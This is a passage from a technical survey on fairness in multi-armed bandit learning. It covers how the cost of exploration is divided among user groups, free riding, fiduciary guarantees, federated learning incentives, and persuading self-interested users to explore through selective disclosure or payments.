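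The proof shows that one batch contains enough information to simulate any single observation another algorithm might have made. For example, suppose the other algorithm would have tried an option whose features are halfway between those of two options in the batch. The average of the two observed rewards has the right mean but half the usual variance, and adding random noise restores the other half. The greedy algorithm therefore has at least as much information after a batch as any other algorithm would have after one round, and it uses that information to choose the best option for the current user.

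The greedy algorithm's regret on the minority is therefore at most Y times that of any other algorithm, plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with T. This holds whether the other algorithm learns from the minority alone or from everyone, so the minority gets close to the better of the two outcomes, which was impossible in the two-bridge example.

The factor Y must be at least 1/ρ² times some power of log T and log d, so with ρ = 0.1 it is at least 100 before counting the logarithms. "Nearly" therefore refers to how fast regret grows with T, and a minority could still lose a good deal over a realistic period. The bound also averages over the possible weights, so it does not rule out harm in a particular case.

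The main limitation is the need for diversity. In the two-bridge example, each route uses one bridge or the other, so the system learns nothing about one bridge from trips over the other. Similarly, the greedy coding assistant never learns from small edits whether large ones work. According to *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020), the probability that a greedy algorithm fails to explore the best arm may not shrink over time, and when it fails, it loses a constant amount in every round. Such an algorithm protects users from the harm of other people's exploration but may give them little of the benefit.

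### Other people's data in hospital models

Data from elsewhere can hurt a subgroup even when no exploration is involved. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models to predict outcomes for intensive care patients at 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group.

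At one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At another hospital, accuracy improved overall and for white patients, but sometimes fell significantly for Black patients and those in the "Other" group. This happened even when the added data came from the same hospital. The models were tested on only 400 patients per hospital, so the figures for small groups are uncertain.

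The cause is probably different from that in the two-bridge example, where every driver would choose the same bridge if they knew its value. In the hospitals, the same measurements may predict different outcomes for different groups, and a model that fits the majority better may fit others worse. The guarantee does not apply here, because its proofs assume that all users get the same expected reward from the same arm.

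Adding more patients from the affected group does not reliably solve the problem. Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship between a group's share of the training data and its accuracy. They also found that choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the target group did not reliably help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. Its experiments indicate that researchers can predict how much a group's share matters from how well the model's internal representation separates the groups.

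Tan and colleagues got the best results for subgroups by combining additional data with calibration, which adjusts a trained model's predicted probabilities to match how often the outcome occurs.

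## Dividing the cost of exploration among users

The policy with the lowest total regret leaves the trials of a shared inferior arm to the group that loses least from each one, as the previous section showed. That group then gains nothing from sharing data on that arm. Baek and Farias treat dividing the trials as a bargaining problem and derive a policy that lets every group gain.

### The group that does all the exploring

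In the simplest example, two groups of users arrive equally often. Group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. Arms 1, 2 and 3 yield average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, with noise of variance 1. Arm 2 is best for group A and arm 3 is best for group B, so using them causes no regret. Trying arm 1 causes a regret of 0.5 for a user in group A and 0.7 for a user in group B.

By the 2 log T/Δ² rule given earlier, group A on its own needs 8 log T trials of arm 1, and group B needs about 4.1 log T. Group A needs more because arm 1 is closer in value to its best arm and therefore harder to rule out. If the groups share data, 8 log T trials are enough for both. The total lost reward is 4 log T if group A makes all the trials and 5.6 log T if group B does. The table gives each quantity divided by log T, and its last row shows the bargaining solution, which is explained below.

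| Arrangement | A's trials | B's trials | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 8.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Sharing data lowers total regret from 6.9 to 4.0, and the whole gain goes to group B. Group A was already worse off, since its best arm yields only 0.5. Baek and Farias prove more generally that, when each group has a fixed set of arms, a group whose best arm is worse than every other group's gains nothing under any policy that minimises total regret.

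A provider can produce this outcome without intending it. The optimistic algorithm KL-UCB, for example, picks the available arm with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is the arm's average reward so far plus the bonus for having little data. The bound for arm 1 rises slowly over time and drops after each trial. When it rises above 0.5, the next member of group A tries the arm, so the bound hardly ever reaches 0.7, the level at which a member of group B would try it. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, group B's regret stopped growing after about 200.

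### The bargaining solution

Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Here it is the regret each group would have if it learned alone, using the best policy for that group. A group's gain is the amount by which sharing data lowers its regret, divided by log T, as T grows without limit.

The *utilitarian solution* maximises the sum of the gains. Since the disagreement point is fixed, this is the same as minimising total regret. The *Nash bargaining solution* instead maximises the *Nash welfare function*, the sum of the logarithms of the gains:

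SW = Σ log(gain of group g), where the logarithm of a zero or negative gain counts as minus infinity.

John Nash proved in 1950 that only this solution satisfies four conditions. No other feasible outcome may be better for one party without being worse for another. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. The outcome must not change when one party's gains are measured in different units, or when options that the parties would not have chosen are removed.

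In the example, let x be group B's share of the 8 log T trials. Group A then gains 4x and group B gains 2.86 − 5.6x. The sum of the logarithms of these gains is highest at x = 0.255, where group A gains 1.02 and group B gains 1.43. At that point, moving a few more trials from A to B would raise A's gain and lower B's by the same percentage, which is 4.9% for 0.1 log T trials.

Every policy that minimises total regret, including KL-UCB, gives group A no gain and so has a Nash welfare of minus infinity. Baek and Farias call such policies "arbitrarily unfair", which overstates the harm. Group A is no worse off than it would be alone, and a policy that gave it even a tiny gain would have a finite score. The measure is also uninformative when a group cannot gain under any policy. If arm 1 were group A's best arm, for example, the group would supply plenty of data on it without incurring regret,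 but no other group could give it data on arm 2. Every policy would then score minus infinity, although there would be no burden to divide.

### How PF-UCB moves the trials

Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), reaches the highest possible Nash welfare in every problem of this kind. It repeats the following steps each time a user arrives:

1. It estimates the average reward of every arm from all the data so far.
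2. Treating these estimates as correct, it calculates what share of each inferior arm's trials each group should make to maximise Nash welfare.
3. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound for each group and puts these arms on a list.
4. If the user's group can use an arm on the list and has made no more than its share of that arm's trials, the user gets that arm. Otherwise, the user gets the arm with the highest estimated reward.

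In the example, arm 1 joins the list when its bound rises above 0.5, because it is then the top arm for group A. If the next user belongs to group B, and group B has made less than 25.5% of the trials so far, the user tries arm 1. KL-UCB would have given this user arm 3. The total number of trials stays at about 8 log T, but a quarter of them now add 0.7 to regret instead of 0.5, so total regret rises from 4.0 to 4.4.

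The *price of fairness* is the fraction of the total gain that the Nash solution gives up. In the example, it is one-seventh, or 14%, in the long run. In the 3,000-round simulation, it was 6.5%, and total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB.

Baek and Farias prove that, for G groups, the Nash solution loses at most a fraction 1 − r(2√G − 1)/G of the total gain. Each group has a maximum gain, which is the most it could gain without making another group worse off than it would be alone, and r is the smallest of these maximums divided by the largest. In the example r is 0.71, so the Nash solution must keep at least 65% of the total gain, and it actually keeps 86%. If r stays fixed as groups are added, the guaranteed share shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√G. With r = 1 and a hundred groups, it is 19%. A policy that maximised the smallest gain would have a weaker guarantee, of order 1/G.

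The typical price of fairness may be much lower than the bound. Baek and Farias generated random problems with ten arms, each available to each group with probability one half. The median price was 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group had access to every arm and the others to only two each, the median rose from 33% to 52% as the number of groups increased.

### Warfarin doses

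The warfarin records come from 21 research groups in nine countries and include the dose that doctors eventually found to be right for each patient. As the previous section showed, every group of patients gains from shared data under the policy with the lowest total regret, but race C and the under-70s gain little. The table compares those gains with the ones under the Nash solution, which Baek and Farias calculate with a version of their method for options that depend on a patient's features, such as weight and genetic variants.

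| Group | Gain with lowest total regret | Gain with Nash solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 23.7 | 25.6 | +8% |
| Race B | 69.2 | 49.4 | −29% |
| Race C | 7.6 | 24.6 | +224% |
| All races | 100.4 | 99.6 | −1% |
| Under 70 | 13.1 | 15.4 | +18% |
| 70 and over | 54.9 | 48.7 | −11% |
| Both age groups | 68.0 | 64.1 | −6% |

Race C's gain more than triples. Almost all of the increase comes from race B, whose gain shrinks but is still the largest. According to the paper's discussion, race B and the over-70s benefit from the change, but its figures show that both do worse under it. The effect is smaller for age. Baek and Farias suggest that this is because patients of different races can have identical features, so a trial on one directly informs the treatment of another, whereas patients from different age groups never have identical features.

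The same overlap raises an objection to the Nash solution. Two patients with identical medical features could get different doses because one belongs to a racial group that has not yet received its share of trial doses. Minimising total regret also burdens some groups more than others, but it does not use a patient's group to choose the dose. According to Baek and Farias, which policy is preferable depends on the application.

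### What a free rider saves

In Baek and Farias's model, a central provider assigns the trials. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) instead considers users who each choose for themselves. One user, the *self-reliant* learner, uses only their own data, and another, the free rider, watches that learner.

A self-reliant learner's regret must grow at least like log T, but Jung and colleagues show that the free rider's regret can stay below a constant forever. The free rider divides time into stretches, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each stretch, they find the arm with the highest average reward for the learner and commit to it for the whole stretch. If the learner has tried some arm too few times, the free rider first tries it the remaining number of times.

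If each stretch adds enough trials per arm to the learner's record, the free rider's chance of picking the wrong arm falls by more than half with each stretch. The expected loss per stretch then falls even though the stretches get longer, and the total expected loss is finite.

The free rider often does not need to see the learner's rewards. If the learner uses a standard UCB algorithm, the free rider only needs to copy the arm the learner has used most often, because a competent learner soon uses the best arm most of the time. Keeping one's results private therefore does not prevent people with the same preferences from free-riding.

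The free rider neither adds to the learner's regret nor helps reduce it. In the earlier example, a self-reliant learner from group A loses about 4 log T, or 55 over a million rounds. If the learner and a free rider from the same group had split the trials equally, each would have lost about 28. Somebody has to make the trials. Jung and colleagues prove that any self-reliant learner who does reasonably well in every problem must try each arm at least on the order of log T times.

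Free-riding is harder when users have different preferences. Suppose each restaurant has several features, such as its noise level, and diners weigh them differently. The free rider can still reach constant regret if their weights are a combination of the other diners' weights, and if they see those weights and everyone's choices and rewards. Without the weights, they may be unable to learn anything. A diner who hates noise and often has a bad evening at a lively restaurant leaves the same record as a diner who loves noise and often has a bad evening at a quiet one, so a free rider who loves noise cannot tell from the record whether to try the restaurant or avoid it. Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider who cannot see the others' weights, or cannot see their rewards, may have regret of order log T like everybody else.

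### No recommendation worse than the default

Another approach is to limit what the provider may ask of any one user. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a recommender whose users arrive one after another and each choose one arm. Every arm has a fixed reward between 0 and H, which a single trial reveals. Without the recommender, each user would take the *default arm*, the one with the highest expected reward at the start.

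The paper defines two guarantees, both of which must hold for each user and after every possible history:

- *Ex-ante individual rationality*: the provider may choose an arm by lottery, but the lottery's expected reward must be at least that of the default arm, given everything the provider knows. This protects the user before the draw.
- *Ex-post individual rationality*: every arm that the lottery could select must meet the same standard. This protects the user after the draw, when the recommendation is known.

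Under either guarantee, the reward a user actually receives may still be lower than the default's. The paper's abstract states that the system never recommends an action it knows to be worse in expectation, but strictly speaking, only the ex-post version ensures this. Someone who uses the system once would take the default arm if acting alone, so either guarantee implies the single-user guarantee. Both are stricter than the single-user guarantee because they must hold after every history, not just on average.

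Bahar and colleagues illustrate the difference with three arms. Each arm's reward is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to a maximum, which is 30 for arm 1, 20 for arm 2 and 10 for arm 3, so their expected rewards are 15, 10 and 5. The first user must get arm 1, the default. If it yields 8, arm 2 meets the ex-post standard, since its expected reward is 10, but arm 3 does not. Under the ex-ante standard, the provider can also choose at random between arm 2, with probability 0.6, and arm 3, with probability 0.4, because the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which equals arm 1's reward.

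The order of the trials can determine whether the provider gets to try both arms. If the lottery selects arm 3 first, the provider can always try arm 2 afterwards. If the provider tries arm 2 first and it yields 8 or less, the provider can never try arm 3, because no better arm is left to balance it in a lottery. If arm 2 comes first and yields 9, later users can get arm 3 with probability 1/4 and arm 2 otherwise, because arm 2's surplus offsets the expected loss from arm 3 and the average is again 8.

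The paper's algorithm plans the order of these lotteries in advance. With enough users, its average reward gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible under the ex-ante guarantee. How much a guarantee lowers the average reward depends on the problem. If arm 1 yields 8, later users get 11.77 on average in the long run with the ex-ante guarantee, 11.71 with the ex-post guarantee and 11.84 with neither. If arm 1 yields 11, both guarantees rule out any exploration, so everyone gets 11 instead of an average of 13.1.

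In the worst cases the loss is far greater. Bahar and colleagues construct problems with K arms in which an unconstrained provider achieves at least H(1 − e^(−K/H)) times the average reward possible under the ex-ante guarantee. With K = 100 and H = 100, this factor is 63. Replacing the ex-ante guarantee with the ex-post one can reduce the average reward by a further factor of order H. The ex-ante guarantee reduces the average reward by at most a factor of 8/7 when the other arms' rewards are equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to H and the default is only slightly better at the start.

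### Compensating those who lose

Users may also be unwilling to share all their results. In *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2025), each agent shares results from some arms and keeps the rest private, as shoppers might review office supplies but not medical products. The paper's algorithm has agents explore only arms whose results they are willing to share. The average regret per agent approaches a constant as more agents join.

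Some agents can end up worse off even when the average result is good. If only one agent is willing to share results from a certain arm, that agent has to try it for everyone, and more often than if it were learning alone. Shao and colleagues simulated ten arms over a million rounds, with each agent sharing results from one arm. The worst-off agent could do worse than an agent running a standard UCB algorithm alone, especially when there were few agents or when few of them shared the good arms.

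Shao and colleagues therefore add payments, which a central platform settles at the end. The platform pays each agent for every use of an inferior arm and charges every agent for the results that others shared. Since nobody knows exactly how much worse an arm is, the platform pays according to a high estimate of the loss and charges according to a low one. After payments, each agent's expected regret is no higher than if it had run UCB alone. Shao and colleagues call this an ex-ante guarantee, meaning that it covers what agents can expect when they join, and an unlucky agent may still end up worse off. The guarantee also requires enough rounds to rule out every inferior arm, and it can fail if the estimates are far off, which is unlikely.

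The platform bears the cost of exploration. Under the formulas, with the settings used in the simulations, it pays about 3,600 times as much for one trial as it charges an agent for one shared result, so it cannot break even until at least that many agents pay for each result. In the simulation it broke even at about 4,000 agents, and with fewer it needs outside money.

The guarantee also assumes that agents follow the algorithm and report truthfully. The payment for using an inferior arm is usually more than the agent loses by using it, so an agent who could choose freely might use such arms just to be paid.

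### Contributions that nobody wants to cut

In *federated learning*, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their raw data. The cost to divide here is the money spent collecting and labelling that data. In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) assume that each agent wants the model to reach a certain expected accuracy on its own kind of data while contributing as few examples as possible.

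A set of contributions is *stable* if every agent reaches its target and none could contribute less and still reach it. It is *envy-free* if no agent could swap contributions with an agent that gives less and still reach its target. In a stable set, no agent contributes more than it would need alone, so each agent gets a form of the single-user guarantee. The targets concern expected accuracy, so the guarantee holds before anyone draws the data, but a particular model may still fall short.

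Envy-free contributions always exist, because everyone can contribute the same large amount, but stable contributions may not exist. Blum and colleagues describe three agents in a circle, each of which can contribute one example or none. An agent reaches its target if it or the agent before it contributes. At least two must contribute for all three to reach their targets. But whenever two contribute, one of them comes right after the other and can stop without missing its own target, even if this makes another agent miss its target. Stable contributions exist when each agent's accuracy responds smoothly to everyone's contributions and always improves with its own.

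Even then, stability can require many more records than the minimum. In an instance of one of Blum and colleagues' constructions, a hundred hospitals each need 1,000 of their own records, and their records are useless to one another. A central hospital also needs 1,000 records. Each of its records is worth a tenth of a local one to the other hospitals, and each of theirs is worth a tenth of a local one to it. The fewest records are needed when the central hospital supplies 10,000 and the others none. But the central hospital then has ten times what it needs, so it can cut its contribution. If it supplies ten records fewer, each of the other hundred must add one, and together those are worth ten records to it. It therefore always has the equivalent of 10,000 records and can keep cutting. In the only stable arrangement, it supplies nothing and the others supply 1,000 each, for a total of 100,000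 records, ten times the minimum. With k hospitals around the centre, the ratio is √k.

Common training methods don't account for these incentives. Blum and colleagues tested federated averaging, in which all agents contribute equally, on images of handwritten characters. Four agents each had 1,600 training images and a target of 70% accuracy. Equal contributions are envy-free, but in this test they were far from stable. An agent that used only a quarter of its images still had a 94% chance of reaching the target on schedule, because the others' data made up for the rest. With a method that requires less from agents who have already reached their targets, that agent's chance was 45%.

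Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, require each agent's error to stay below a limit ε with high probability, instead of on average. They show that as ε shrinks, even the best equilibrium can cost more than any fixed multiple of the minimum. They propose that a planner decide how much data each agent contributes and reimburse its costs. An agent's net payoff then depends only on whether the model meets that agent's error limit, so the agent has no reason to misdescribe its data to get a smaller quota.

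Reimbursement requires a budget. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for two agents and a broad class of payment rules, no scheme except reimbursement keeps agents honest when the planner can only approximate the cheapest contributions. The planner can recover some of the money by charging each agent a fixed fee. Agents will join as long as the fee is less than they would spend to learn on their own, but that amount depends on their data, which the planner does not know. A fee low enough for every agent to join may not cover the costs.

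## Getting self-interested users to explore

Most of the schemes in the previous section let a central provider decide who tries which arm. A navigation app or a restaurant guide can only give advice, which its users may ignore. Suppose users arrive one after another, and each chooses one arm and then leaves. Each user bears any loss from their own trial and gets none of the later benefit, so they pick whichever arm looks best to them. To come close to the global optimum, the provider has to change what looks best, either by controlling what users know or by paying them.

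### Telling users less

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, show that a provider can get more exploration by withholding results. They mention a case in which an Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. Parents then overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, though the evidence was far from statistically significant. The operations in Israel almost stopped, so there was almost no further evidence to collect.

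A small example shows what withholding results can achieve. Arm 1's reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2's reward is 2 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Each arm's reward is the same for every user, so a single trial reveals it. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first user tries arm 1. If the provider publishes the result, the second user tries arm 2 only if arm 1's reward was 0. If it was 1, everyone stays with arm 1 and nobody finds out whether arm 2's reward is 2.

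Now suppose the provider gives the second user only a recommendation. It recommends arm 2 whenever arm 1 paid nothing, and also with probability q when arm 1 paid 1. The user knows this rule but not what arm 1 paid. Following a recommendation of arm 2 gains 0.5 on average if arm 1 paid nothing, and loses 0.5 on average if it paid 1. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the loss is 0.6 × q × 0.5 = 0.3q. Following the recommendation is worthwhile if 0.3q is at most 0.2, so q can be as high as 2/3.

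There is still a 0.2 chance that arm 1 gave a reward of 1 and arm 2 is untested. In that case, the provider can always have the third user test arm 2. This lowers the third user's expected reward by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but in the other cases the provider knows both values, and its advice to take arm 2 when it is better is worth 0.3. From the fourth user on, everybody gets the better arm.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Each later user |
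|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Full disclosure | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recommendations with q = 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Planner who decides for everyone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The later users gain because the second user gives up a benefit. Under full disclosure, the first user's result would be worth 0.2 to the second user. The provider uses all of that benefit to get arm 2 tested, which leaves the second user with 0.6, the same as someone with no information. With five or more users, the total reward is higher than under full disclosure. A planner who could decide for everyone would start with arm 2, which no first user would choose without being paid, and would get 0.4 more in total, however many users there are.

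Every user in the example expects at least the 0.6 they would get alone, so the single-user guarantee holds, as it does whenever users choose their own arms. But it holds only on average. When arm 1 has yielded 1 and the provider recommends arm 2, the provider knows that this user will lose 0.5 on average. Bahar and colleagues suggest that users would see such advice as a betrayal of trust, and their stricter guarantees rule it out.

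### The general constraint

An algorithm is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if following its advice is always in the user's interest, given the initial beliefs and the provider's rule. If μᵢ is the average reward of arm i, the condition for every user and every pair of arms i and j is

E[μᵢ − μⱼ | the provider recommends i, and earlier users obeyed] ≥ 0.

The recommended arm must look at least as good to the user as any other arm, once the user has taken the recommendation itself into account as evidence. This requirement is stricter than making users no worse off than they would be without the provider.

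For two arms with fixed values, Kremer and colleagues rewrite the condition in terms of expected gains and losses. The user's expected gain when the provider already knows that arm 2 is better must be at least as large as the expected loss when the user is the first to try it. The best policy has each user explore as much as this condition allows before it asks the next user to explore. It starts with the cases where arm 1 gave the lowest reward, because the expected loss from trying arm 2 is smallest there.

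In their own example, arm 1's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and arm 2's anywhere from −5 to 5, so the means are 2 and 0. Under full disclosure, the second user tries arm 2 only if arm 1 paid less than 0. With a recommendation, the provider can raise this limit to 1, because values between −1 and 1 average 0. The third user can then explore if arm 1 paid between 1 and 2.46, the fourth up to 3.57, the fifth up to 4.45, and the sixth in the remaining cases. (The paper puts the third user's limit at 3.23 and has the fourth user finish, but its incentive constraint gives the figures here.)

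The number of explorers does not grow with the number of users. Over all possible values of arm 1, the expected loss from trying arm 2 adds up to the difference between the means, which is 2. Each user from the third on can take on at least 0.42 of this loss, so five more users are always enough to cover it. The average loss per user, compared with a planner who decides for everyone, therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the number of users. With few users, some tests are not worth making. If there are only ten, the third user should not try arm 2 when arm 1 has yielded more than about 2.4.

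These results assume that users know their place in line. If they have no idea, the conflict disappears, because each user then wants what is best for the average user. In the first example, the provider could start with arm 2 even if there were only two users. A user told to take arm 2 loses 0.1 on average if they are first, but gains 1.4 on average if they are second, because by then the provider knows that arm 2 pays 2. The user is four times as likely to be first as second, but the gain is 14 times the loss, so it is worth obeying. Kremer and colleagues warn that users would then have a reason to put effort into finding out their place.

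### Hiding exploration among many users

When rewards are noisy, one trial is not enough. Mansour and colleagues therefore hide exploration repeatedly, in phases of L users each:

1. The provider first recommends arm 1 to at least L users and works out which arm now looks better.
2. In each later phase, it picks one of the L users at random and recommends arm 2 to that user.
3. It recommends the better-looking arm to the rest of the phase.

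A user told to take arm 2 doesn't know whether they are the explorer or whether arm 2 really looks better. They will obey if L is large enough:

L ≥ 1 + (μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰) / E[max(Y, 0)],

where μ₁⁰ and μ₂⁰ are the arms' expected rewards at the start, and Y is how much better arm 2 looks than arm 1 after the first results. In the first example this gives 1 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.5, which corresponds to the earlier limit of q = 2/3.

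The phases must be much longer when arm 2 looks poor. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example in which arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If arm 1's reward is more than 0.1, the provider can recommend arm 2 to the second user with a probability of at most 1/81, so the formula for L gives phases of 81 users. Under a simpler rule in *Exploration and Persuasion*, each user becomes an explorer with a fixed probability, which must be below a third of the expected value of max(Y, 0). In this example, that probability must be below 1/600.

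Once the provider has some results for each arm, it can let any bandit algorithm choose the arm for the hidden place in each phase. Mansour and colleagues prove that this multiplies the algorithm's expected regret by at most a constant, which depends on the initial beliefs and can be very large.

### How many users it takes

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) finds that the provider can stop hiding exploration once it has enough results for each arm. It can then switch to Thompson sampling, and users will follow the advice in their own interest. If all arms have the same expected reward at the start, Thompson sampling needs no initial data. The need for consent therefore adds a one-time loss instead of multiplying regret. The provider must fix the date of the switch in advance, because a switch that depended on the results would reveal something about them.

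Collecting the initial data can still take a very long time. Consider the case most favourable to the provider, in which it recommends arm 2 to only one user if it is worse than arm 1 and to all T users if it is better. Users will obey only if the expected gain covers the expected loss, so any scheme that is certain to try arm 2 needs

T ≥ E[loss when arm 2 is worse] / E[gain when arm 2 is better].

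Suppose each trial either succeeds or fails, and users initially expect success rates of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. If they hold these beliefs about as firmly as they would after seeing ten trials of each arm, the bound is 11 users. If they hold them as firmly as they would after seeing a hundred, it is more than 4,000. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the required number typically grows exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs.

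The number of arms usually matters less. The number of users needed grows only in proportion to the number of arms if every arm might turn out better than the highest initial expectation for any arm. Otherwise it can grow exponentially. A user told to try an unpromising arm could instead pick one of the others at random. With many others, the average reward of that choice is almost certain to be close to what the user expected, so the provider can almost never have learned anything that makes the unpromising arm look better than a random pick.

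When only one arm is familiar, firm beliefs about it hinder exploration less, and the difficulty grows much more slowly as those beliefs get firmer. But the method fails completely if users know that arm's value exactly and expect less from the others. This happens with the coding assistant, because everyone knows what small edits save and expects less from large ones. The provider starts with no information of its own, so its first recommendation of a large edit can only be an experiment, and a user who makes just one choice will refuse it.

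### Paying users to explore

In a 2014 model by Frazier and colleagues, which Mansour and colleagues describe, the planner can persuade self-interested users to explore by offering each of them money to take the recommended arm, without relying on withholding information.

In the coding example, a small edit saves one minute and a user expects a large one to save 2p minutes, where p is the current belief. The payment must therefore be worth 1 − 2p minutes to the user. The first payment is worth half a minute. Each failure lowers the belief, so the next payment must be larger. If the provider pays for tests until one succeeds or it reaches a set maximum, the trade-off between its budget and users' reward is as follows.

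| Maximum number of tests | Expected total payment (minutes) | Expected gain per later user (minutes) | Net gain with 100 later users (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2.91 | 0.168 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 6.38 | 0.223 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 13.76 | 0.247 | 10.9 |

The second ten tests are a greater burden than the first ten but add a benefit of only 0.024 minutes per later user. With a thousand later users, they would still be worth doing.

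A provider can also combine payments with selective disclosure. Kremer and colleagues argue that it should then spend its whole budget on the second user, so that more exploration happens early, but in the first two-arm example it can do better by paying the first user. Paying that user 0.1 is enough to get them to try arm 2, and everyone after that gets 0.95, as under the planner. Paying the second user 0.1 instead ensures that arm 2 is tested at that point, but this helps only the third user, who gains 0.15.

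Mansour and colleagues give two reasons to be careful about paying users to explore. First, the people who accept may not be typical. Paying patients to join a medical trial attracts poorer patients, and discounts attract customers who care most about price. Second, money does not fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

### Selling the results

A provider can also charge for information. In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (Pavamana and Singh, 2026), players face the same arms over many rounds. A central server gives each player a small payment for every result they share and charges a price B each time a player buys the others' new results on one arm. Players can see how often the others have tried each arm, but they must pay to see the results. Under the paper's algorithm, Buying-UCB, a player buys only if the arm might still be the best and there are at least B times as many new results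 as the player already has.

The price determines how much the players learn from each other. Leaving out what players pay for information, the main term in the bound on the group's regret is proportional to the smaller of M and B + 1. If information is free, the whole group loses about as much as one player would alone. If B is at least M − 1, the bound is the same as for M players who learn separately.

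A profit-maximising server may set a price close to that level. In simulations with 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, profit was highest at a price of about 10 with 20 players and about 45 with 50 players. At a price of 45, the factor in the bound is 46 out of a possible 50, so the bound guarantees players almost none of the benefit of sharing. Their actual regret may be lower than the bound.

Pavamana and Singh assume that players share every result, and the algorithm makes players explore even when it is not in their interest. The scheme therefore does not show that rewards would persuade people to share or explore. Pavamana and Singh leave for future work both the decision to share and the theory of how the server should set its price.

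### Commitment and trust

Selective disclosure works only if users believe that the provider will stick to its rule. In the first example, once arm 1 has given a reward of 1, a provider with many users to come would want to send the second user to arm 2 for certain. A user who expected this would compare a gain of 0.2 with a loss of 0.3 and stay with arm 1. Mansour and colleagues assume that users trust the provider's commitment, and that they either trust that following its recommendations is in their interest or can check this, perhaps through a third party. The travel site TripAdvisor, Kremer and colleagues' main example, keeps its ranking formula secret, so its users cannot check it.

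Users must also work out what a recommendation implies. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) propose a system that requires less of this reasoning. It shows each user the choices and rewards of a subset of earlier users. The subsets are fixed before any results come in, so the system cannot pick results to suit its purpose, and users can judge the arms by what they see. Some early users form separate "focus groups". In a small group, an arm may do badly at first by chance, which leads the next members to try another. Later users see the results of several groups and so learn about more arms. Immorlica and colleagues prove that regret grows at the best possible rate in the long run, and recent versions of the paper add a numerical study.

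Real people may not act on small advantages. Participants in the experiment by Boyce and colleagues often failed to explore even when it was in their interest. A provider that leaves users indifferent, as with q = 2/3, should therefore expect many of them to refuse. Lowering q a little gives them a reason to obey, but this may not be enough if they are careless. Chakarov and colleagues construct a problem in which the provider can learn the best arm if users avoid every clearly inferior arm, but not if they sometimes accept one that is slightly inferior.

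### Users with other sources of information

The provider's influence depends on knowing more than its users do, but drivers can hear traffic reports on the radio, and diners can ask their friends. Chakarov and colleagues study a case in which each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing all earlier results. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. If arm 1's reward is more than 0.4, informed users will refuse to try arm 2. The provider can't tell who is informed, so the only advice it can be sure everyone will follow is to take arm 1, and arm 2 remains untested.

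The difficulty comes largely from requiring every user to obey. In the first two-arm example, if half the users knew the first result, the other half would still follow a recommendation with q = 2/3, and exploration would just take longer. Chakarov and colleagues drop the requirement and let the provider send any message. Users may then choose any arm that is not clearly worse than another given what they know. They prove that the provider can learn the best arm in their example under these rules. In other problems with private information, no policy succeeds.

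Users who can wait also have an advantage. The second user in the two-arm example gets 0.6 by choosing now but would get 0.95 by letting two others go first. Kremer and colleagues avoid this form of free-riding by giving each user only one chance to act, at a fixed time.

A rival provider can undermine selective disclosure in a similar way. If the rival has no data, it can offer the second user only 0.6, which is no better than following the recommendation. If it has the first user's result and publishes it, the second user can get 0.8 by switching, and the original provider loses the user who would have explored. A provider that withholds information can therefore sustain exploration more easily when providers don't pool their data.

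## Users who compete for the same scarce thing

In the bandit problems so far, users have affected each other only through information. When two people want the same flat, radio channel or road, what one takes also leaves less for the other.

### Two users and two options

Suppose that in each round two users choose between an option worth 10 and one worth 4, and split the reward equally if they choose the same one. The option worth 10 is better for each user whatever the other does. It gives 5 instead of 4 if the other user takes it too, and 10 instead of 2 if not. So both take it and get 5 each, a total of 10. If they took different options, the total would be 14.

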